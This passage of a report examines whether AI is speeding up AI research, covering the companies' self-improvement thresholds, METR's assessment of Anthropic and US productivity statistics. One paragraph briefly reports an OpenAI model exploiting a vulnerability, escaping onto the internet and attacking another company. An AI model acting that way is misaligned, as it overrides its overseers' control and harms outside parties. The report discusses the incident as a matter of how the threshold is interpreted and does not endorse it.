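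Google DeepMind is even less precise, since it doesn't specify how much faster "substantially" is or which years count as history. If the baseline included recent years in which AI had already sped up the research, progress would have to be faster still to cross the same threshold. OpenAI avoids this problem by fixing its baseline in 2024, but it still has to decide which later models count as a "generation" of progress comparable to the step from its o1 model to o3.

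### What must a company do when it crosses a threshold?

OpenAI has the strictest written rule. At the High level, it must strengthen its security controls. At the Critical level, it must stop further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not specified them when it published the framework. The rule therefore halts development only until OpenAI, which writes the standard, considers it finished.

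OpenAI's response to a possible cybersecurity risk gives some idea of how the company might behave. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training continued. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* was describing preparations to release the model. Although the delays were real and the evidence in August was only preliminary, the company's response fell well short of a complete halt.

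OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. It began rewriting the framework that August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The following month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. The rewrite may change or remove the thresholds in the table.

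Google DeepMind need not stop development. When AI has substantially accelerated research, the company recommends security level 3, which includes measures to prevent anyone from accessing a model alone and to stop outsiders from stealing it. For full automation, it recommends level 4, which adds measures to isolate the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But it may accept weaker security if it judges its existing protections adequate, for instance because similar models elsewhere are no better protected. Before releasing such a model, or using it internally in high-risk ways, the company also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

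In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said such a promise made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky argued for the change, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post about whether the company had broken faith with people who relied on its earlier promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

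Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development activities, and systematic checks for dangerous behaviour in its models. For the industry, it recommends security strong enough to withstand attacks from the best-equipped governments and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but it will not promise to meet this higher standard alone.

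Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This case probably matters most, since competition was the reason Anthropic gave up its old pledge.

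Crossing one of these thresholds therefore commits a company to less than the word "threshold" suggests. This makes the thresholds weaker as triggers, but they can still be useful as warnings, because a government could take a company's announcement more seriously than the company's own policy requires.

### Who checks the measurements?

The companies choose these thresholds, collect most of the evidence and decide whether they have crossed them. Their incentives could bias that decision. A company that admits to crossing a threshold may have to delay a product, while one that wants to impress investors may exaggerate how much AI has sped up its work.

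*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations helped evaluate the biological and cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, but that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. It also asks OpenAI to define a "superhuman research-scientist agent", since AI already outperforms people at many narrow tasks. The critique is right that this phrase leaves the company a lot of room for interpretation.

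The cyber threshold has already caused such a dispute. In 2026 an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI had been treating its newest model as High, not Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. The threshold could also be read as covering only more severe vulnerabilities, such as those that give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. If experts can disagree about a threshold after a model has broken into another company, they will surely disagree about one that depends on the pace of research.

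Companies can't hand over the whole task to outsiders, because much of the best evidence exists only inside the laboratories. Google DeepMind plans to use its own progress in accelerating research as evidence, alongside tests of its models. It reasons that no outside group is likely to try significantly harder than it does to automate AI research. This is sensible, but it makes outsiders' access to the evidence crucial. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

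Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. At least one outside reviewer must examine a nearly unredacted version of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its reasoning or redactions.

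The reviewers cannot veto a decision. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk report is adequate, and the reviewers may finish after the board has received it. But when the reviewers disagree with Anthropic, their review makes an informed disagreement public. METR's review of Anthropic's July models, for example, raised doubts about the early warning threshold.

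Much of the evidence on automated AI research is not public. Cotra concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic has since made its own announcement on the question. But in the published assessment, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, along with METR's reasons for thinking that AI was mainly responsible for the continued speed-up. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on these points. That is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, but far less open than the productivity figures, which have published methods and regular releases.

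## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and AI was probably the main reason the pace stayed so high. Both estimates come from METR, and most of the evidence for the second is secret. Other measures range from timing individual programmers to tracking how well OpenAI's models predict text. Most also suggest a speed-up, but its estimated size varies, and some of the measures have serious flaws.

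### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes data on reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up from AI, and its forecasts for a future model.

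METR worked from Anthropic's records on the unreleased models and did not test them itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try them. METR dated an unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. These models matter because one may already be helping to build its successor while the public still uses the previous generation.

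The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, since early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 percent. The index avoids this problem by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared on the same scale, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took.

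"Twice as fast" therefore means that Anthropic's models gain about twice as many index points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart in several ways, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. As models have steadily gained points, the length of the tasks they can complete has grown exponentially. If that relationship holds, a doubled slope means that task length now doubles twice as often.

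METR's central estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's alternative analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Its overall judgement is "around twice", though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

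The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The 1.4 figure deserves more attention, because readers who hear only that "AI progress has doubled" will probably assume this applies to the whole industry.

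The result also concerns well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, mentions METR's own warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Choosing which research idea to pursue is one such task.

Even so, the finding surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of the reason is that outsiders see only the public models. The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released its first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. One could argue that from the public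 models alone.

### Was AI the cause?

After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, is due to AI. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times.

This share applies to the current acceleration, but METR thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. An objection by nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, points to one possible factor. The progress of OpenAI's models on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's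 models had no such speed-up until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Perhaps Anthropic was late to benefit from the same technique.

Evidence from Epoch AI gives this objection some support. Epoch tested four capability metrics and found acceleration in three, including its own index, apparently because of reasoning models. The objection would also help explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes models from other companies, some of which had sped up earlier.

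METR had access to reinforcement learning data that might help settle the matter, but its reasoning is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how well it has answered the objection.

Hiring may have mattered too. According to dprkay, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment named it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. When dprkay treated the arrival of Mythos as a one-off jump followed by a new trend, the later slope was 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one, which is a substantial acceleration but less than a doubling. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently.

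Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, since rivals would want a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace. The redacted evidence might not settle the argument anyway. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Some of METR's team disagreed about the conclusions.

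### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, observed or expected, with AI as a plausible cause. A measured speed-up of 1.9 is close to that threshold, so the exact wording of announcements matters.

In April 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, in the document accompanying its Mythos Preview model. The following month, METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it nearly useless for judging the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report.

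The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

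METR published its review on 5 November, along with the main assessment. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", and that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's statement could be literally true and still mislead readers. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's interval includes values well above and below both.

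Anthropic's estimates had been rising. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, and about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

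The policy allows a company to act on an expectation, so the amended filing settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but not whether progress had actually doubled. Companies can be sued for leaving important risks out of a securities filing, which may explain why investors received a plainer answer in November than the public had in August.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

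If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one input. Two formulas express Cotra's conversion of one figure into the other.

If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate and algorithms used to supply a share *s* of progress, then:

speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ *s*

By this calculation, a doubling of overall progress implies a 2.5-fold to threefold speed-up in algorithms. Cotra widens the range to between twofold and threefold because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

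Cotra converts the speed-up in algorithms into a labour uplift using a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output depends on each input raised to a power. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute a power of one half each, so with no additional chips, the labour uplift is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the same formulas to the range of figures in the assessment, assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress and that AI caused all the acceleration.

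| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 1.15–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 2.4–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 |

Cotra's guess of about ten for late 2026 also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips roughly made up for this. Hiring continues at about the same rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially more or less than ten.

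This calculation assumes that progress on the capability index tracks growth in effective compute. It also assumes that the old split between algorithms and training compute is roughly right, as is the balance between labour and experiments. Greenblatt uses a slightly larger exponent for labour, 0.55 instead of 0.5, so a 2.5-fold to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires a labour uplift of about five to seven. The most doubtful assumption may be that AI caused the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was mostly catching up with an existing technique, the labour uplift can't be calculated from the change in pace.

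Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, surprisingly close to her estimate. But people have often misjudged how much AI speeds them up.

### Measuring the people directly

The best-known evidence on this question is METR's trial from early 2025. METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks took them 19 percent longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The tools from that period are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

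In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, the original developers seemed to finish tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the new ones 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

By February 2026, METR had concluded that these figures were unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the sort of task that would have shown a large benefit. Another developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

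METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up. The trial failed partly because AI had become so useful, which is some evidence of a speed-up but doesn't show how large it was.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but again rely on self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week. The speed gain on that task is enormous, but the dashboard isn't valuable enough to the project to justify a week of work, so the researcher would never have spent that long on it.

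The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians on three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, so a laboratory that asks its staff how much faster they work will probably overestimate AI's effect on that progress. Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

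Most of these workers were not at leading AI laboratories, and they had no access to unreleased models. The survey therefore can't rule out a tenfold uplift at Anthropic, but it does show why the Anthropic staff's own estimate of a twelvefold uplift should count for little.

Kwa estimates the uplift without surveying anyone, starting from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work are equally important, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

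More code may be worth little without more of everything else, so Kwa varied how easily code can substitute for other research work. The estimated uplift stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would use the time they saved to do other things, and they would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extraordinarily fast. If it were a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed would explain the same growth in code. When Kwa assumed instead that AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

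The quality of the code is a bigger problem. Developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as wordy as it used to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around two. People may also write code just because it has become easy or fun. A reader of Kwa's post on LessWrong said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

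Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with reading, planning and writing would add to this, but 2.5 is far below Cotra's ten. By Cotra's formulas, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate for all developers and well below its estimate for Anthropic.

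Timing may account for part of the difference. Code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times, so researchers were probably getting more help by October than in the spring. METR's 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025, including the months when AI was helping less. As for the rest of the difference, either AI helps with much more than code, or other factors contributed more than METR thinks, or the formulas are wrong. An uplift between three and ten seems reasonable for late 2026, though ten is not a measurement.

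### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Loss is the logarithm of *perplexity*, which measures the same thing on another scale. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and if the probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

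In November 2026, OpenAI released the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it. The ratio between the two rates depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

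This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which the measure leaves out. The ratio is so high partly because the loss fell so slowly in the earlier period.

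OpenAI's history suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that it coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining in those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could have applied all the improvements its researchers had been saving up and used chips it had not been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone crediting AI for the break should first rule it out. That seems right, and the loss record alone can't rule it out.

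OpenAI admits that it used a small amount of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic had kept improving its pretraining in the years when OpenAI had not. The two companies used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

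According to Techkoll, METR found no jump in benchmark scores in either Epoch AI's index or an index of its own, though one might expect such a jump if loss fell so much faster. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December. Models can also get better at using additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output before 2026 and more from pretraining since. Benchmark scores would then rise steadily even though the source of the progress had changed. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits what OpenAI was doing in those years.

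### Benchmarks and real research

Nearly all the evidence of acceleration comes from tests with clear answers. METR's survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Data from inside the companies show the difficulty. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work by their own staff. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. At those ratios, a model with a benchmark-based horizon of 40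 hours, or one working week, would have a horizon of only about an hour on real work inside either company.

A large gap between performance on benchmarks and on messy work is compatible with a real acceleration, since models could be improving at both twice as fast as before. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, benchmark scores will increasingly overstate how much research AI can take over.

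METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest a similar limit. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers there described "signs of life" that this might change soon. Any acceleration from AI so far has therefore come largely from making human researchers more productive.

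## What do the economic statistics show so far?

US productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but far too slowly to meet the economists' threshold of 2.4 to 4 percent annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, the latest full year with official figures. Some other statistics, such as interest rates and the share of income going to owners of capital, look a little more like the start of a transformation, but they have other plausible explanations.

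### Output per hour

In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced that output per hour in businesses outside farming had grown at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Businesses produced more while total hours stayed the same. This figure covers only one quarter, but if the rate lasted, it would slightly exceed the 4.8 percent a year that corresponds to the bottom of the economists' range.

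One quarter of productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent is poor evidence that such fast growth will last. The annual rate shows what would happen if the quarter's growth continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent in those three months, and converting this to an annual rate magnifies any error about fourfold. BLS's first estimate, dated 5 November in *Productivity*, its list of releases, was 3.6 percent. BLS had to raise its estimate of the quarter's output by only about 0.3 percent to get from 3.6 to 4.9.

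Quarterly growth also swings widely. *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026) reports growth of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8 percent in the fourth. BLS had first estimated the fourth-quarter rate at 2.8 percent. For the first quarter of 2026, Quartz (2026) reported growth of 0.3 percent, down from a first estimate of 0.8. BLS must since have lowered the 5.2 percent figure too, because it now describes 4.9 percent as the highest rate since 2020. Anyone who had announced a transformation based on the 5.2 percent figure would have had to retract the claim within months.

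Productivity growth is steadier over longer periods. Output per hour has risen by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, close to the 2.4 percent of the latest four quarters. That is well above the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but only slightly above the long-run average of 2.2 percent. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports average growth of 2.5 percent a year since early 2023, slower than the 3.3 percent a year during the last technology boom, from 1996 to 2004.

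Output per hour at corporations outside finance rose 5 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 2.4 percent for business as a whole. At least one of the two series probably mismeasures how much companies produced. Corporations outside finance make up about 65 percent of the US economy, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, so if both figures were right, productivity in the remaining businesses would have fallen by more than 2 percent, which is hard to believe. In manufacturing, meanwhile, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent.

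It is also doubtful that AI started the improvement. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson dates the faster trend from mid-2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better. Syverson adds that AI may be contributing by now even if something else came first, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth continues. A decade of growth at 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 would leave income per person about 7 percent higher, a welcome gain but not one on the scale of an industrial revolution.

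### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the three economists behind the TFP threshold, has bet on faster productivity growth against Robert Gordon, an economist who was pessimistic about productivity in the 2020s. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by Brynjolfsson's colleague Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

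He is well ahead in the bet. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent over the first six and three-quarter years, so it needs to average only about 0.8 percent over the remaining three and a quarter. Growth was nearly twice that in the slow years before the pandemic. He will probably win, though a deep recession or a large revision to the data could still make him lose.

A win would be weak evidence of transformative AI, because the 1.8 percent threshold is below the average since 1947 and the terms don't require AI to be the cause. McAfee reports that Daniel Rock, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on this subject, thinks any effect of AI now visible in the national figures probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT) is still too new to show up. If Rock is right, the statistics so far are a test of a different technology from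 the one METR studied at Anthropic.

### Total factor productivity

The economists set their threshold in TFP rather than output per hour. The table shows the threshold alongside the averages from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| | TFP growth per year | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
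| 2024 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Economists' threshold | 2.4–4% | 4.8–8% |

TFP growth has recovered from the slump of the 2010s, but it would have to triple from its 2025 rate to reach even the bottom of the range. It also slowed in 2025, a year in which AI improved and spread quickly. Of that year's 2.2 percent growth in output per hour, additional capital accounted for about 0.9 points, a more educated and experienced workforce for 0.4, and TFP for 0.8. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

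A single year of TFP growth can also mislead. TFP grew by 3.9 percent in 2021, almost the top of the economists' range, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. It fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, as the distortions of the pandemic faded.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* also includes a TFP series adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. This series should more closely reflect real improvements in technology and efficiency, as The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, explains. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, ordinary TFP grew at an average annual rate of about 1.1 percent, while the adjusted version fell by about 0.4 percent. In each of the first two quarters of 2026, the adjusted version fell at an annual rate of more than 2 percent.

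American firms surely didn't become that much worse at using technology in six months, so the quarterly series must still be very noisy. It also ends before the strong third quarter. But if AI were already raising efficiency a lot, this series is one of the first places economists would expect to see it, and the figures have moved in the opposite direction. Fed researchers quoted by Bove (2026) in Fortune compare the present with the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom had begun but was not yet visible in the data.

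Official TFP figures also arrive slowly. BLS published the national figure for 2025 in March 2026, as a preliminary estimate that sorts capital into only 6 types instead of the usual 90. The 2025 figures for major industries followed on 20 November 2026, almost eleven months after the year ended. BLS released the 2023 figures for detailed manufacturing industries in June 2026, about two and a half years after that year ended.

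METR found that progress at Anthropic had been faster since October 2025, but the official annual figures for total factor productivity end in December 2025, so they cover less than three months of the faster period. The 2026 figure will probably appear in spring 2027. If Anthropic's pace holds, its models will by then have improved as much since the speed-up began as they would have in about three years at the old rate.

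### Have the sectors that use AI sped up more?

National averages could hide a large effect in a few industries. AI use varies widely between sectors. It is most common in information (which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing), finance and professional services, and least common in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. If AI were raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased more in the first group than in the second.

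Syverson tested this in August 2026. For each sector, he calculated the change in its hours-weighted contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. He compared these changes with the share of firms in each sector that said in a 2025 Census Bureau survey that they used AI, giving more weight to firms with more employees.

Productivity tended to accelerate more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. It was weak mainly because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms used AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson rightly warns against relying on this result. With so few sectors, dropping the one that fits worst will make almost any relationship look stronger.

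The dates are also a problem, because the later period starts in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, while the survey measured AI use in 2025. Growth in a sector full of well-run, computer-literate firms might have sped up in 2021 for other reasons, and the sector might then have adopted AI early. Its faster growth would look like evidence in this test that AI had helped. A stronger test would compare each sector's growth before and after it started using AI, but there aren't yet enough years of data after adoption.

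As a rough check, the table compares each sector's TFP growth in 2024 with its average since 2019. The 2024 figures come from BLS's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025), and the averages come from BLS's *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026).

| Sector | AI use | TFP growth per year, 2019–2024 | TFP growth, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
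| Information | High | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Finance and insurance | High | −0.4% | −0.8% |
| Professional and technical services | High | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Retail | Low | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Mining | Low | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Construction | Low | −0.7% | 1.2% |
| Hotels and restaurants | Low | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The three sectors that use the most AI all did worse in 2024 than their own recent averages. One year is weak evidence, but the table shows no sign that AI was speeding these sectors up. Professional and technical services are still the most encouraging case for AI over the whole period. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) attributes to them about 0.2 points of the 0.3-point rise in TFP's contribution to growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2024. But most of the later period came before generative AI was in wide use.

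The 2025 industry figures aren't encouraging either. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to the Targeted News Service summary of the release. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, but the counts aren't strictly comparable because the 2024 list includes manufacturing as a whole as well as its two parts.

More recent productivity growth in the information sector does look like an effect of AI. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Productivity has long grown faster there than in the whole economy, averaging 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so about 6 percentage points of the latest increase are unusual.

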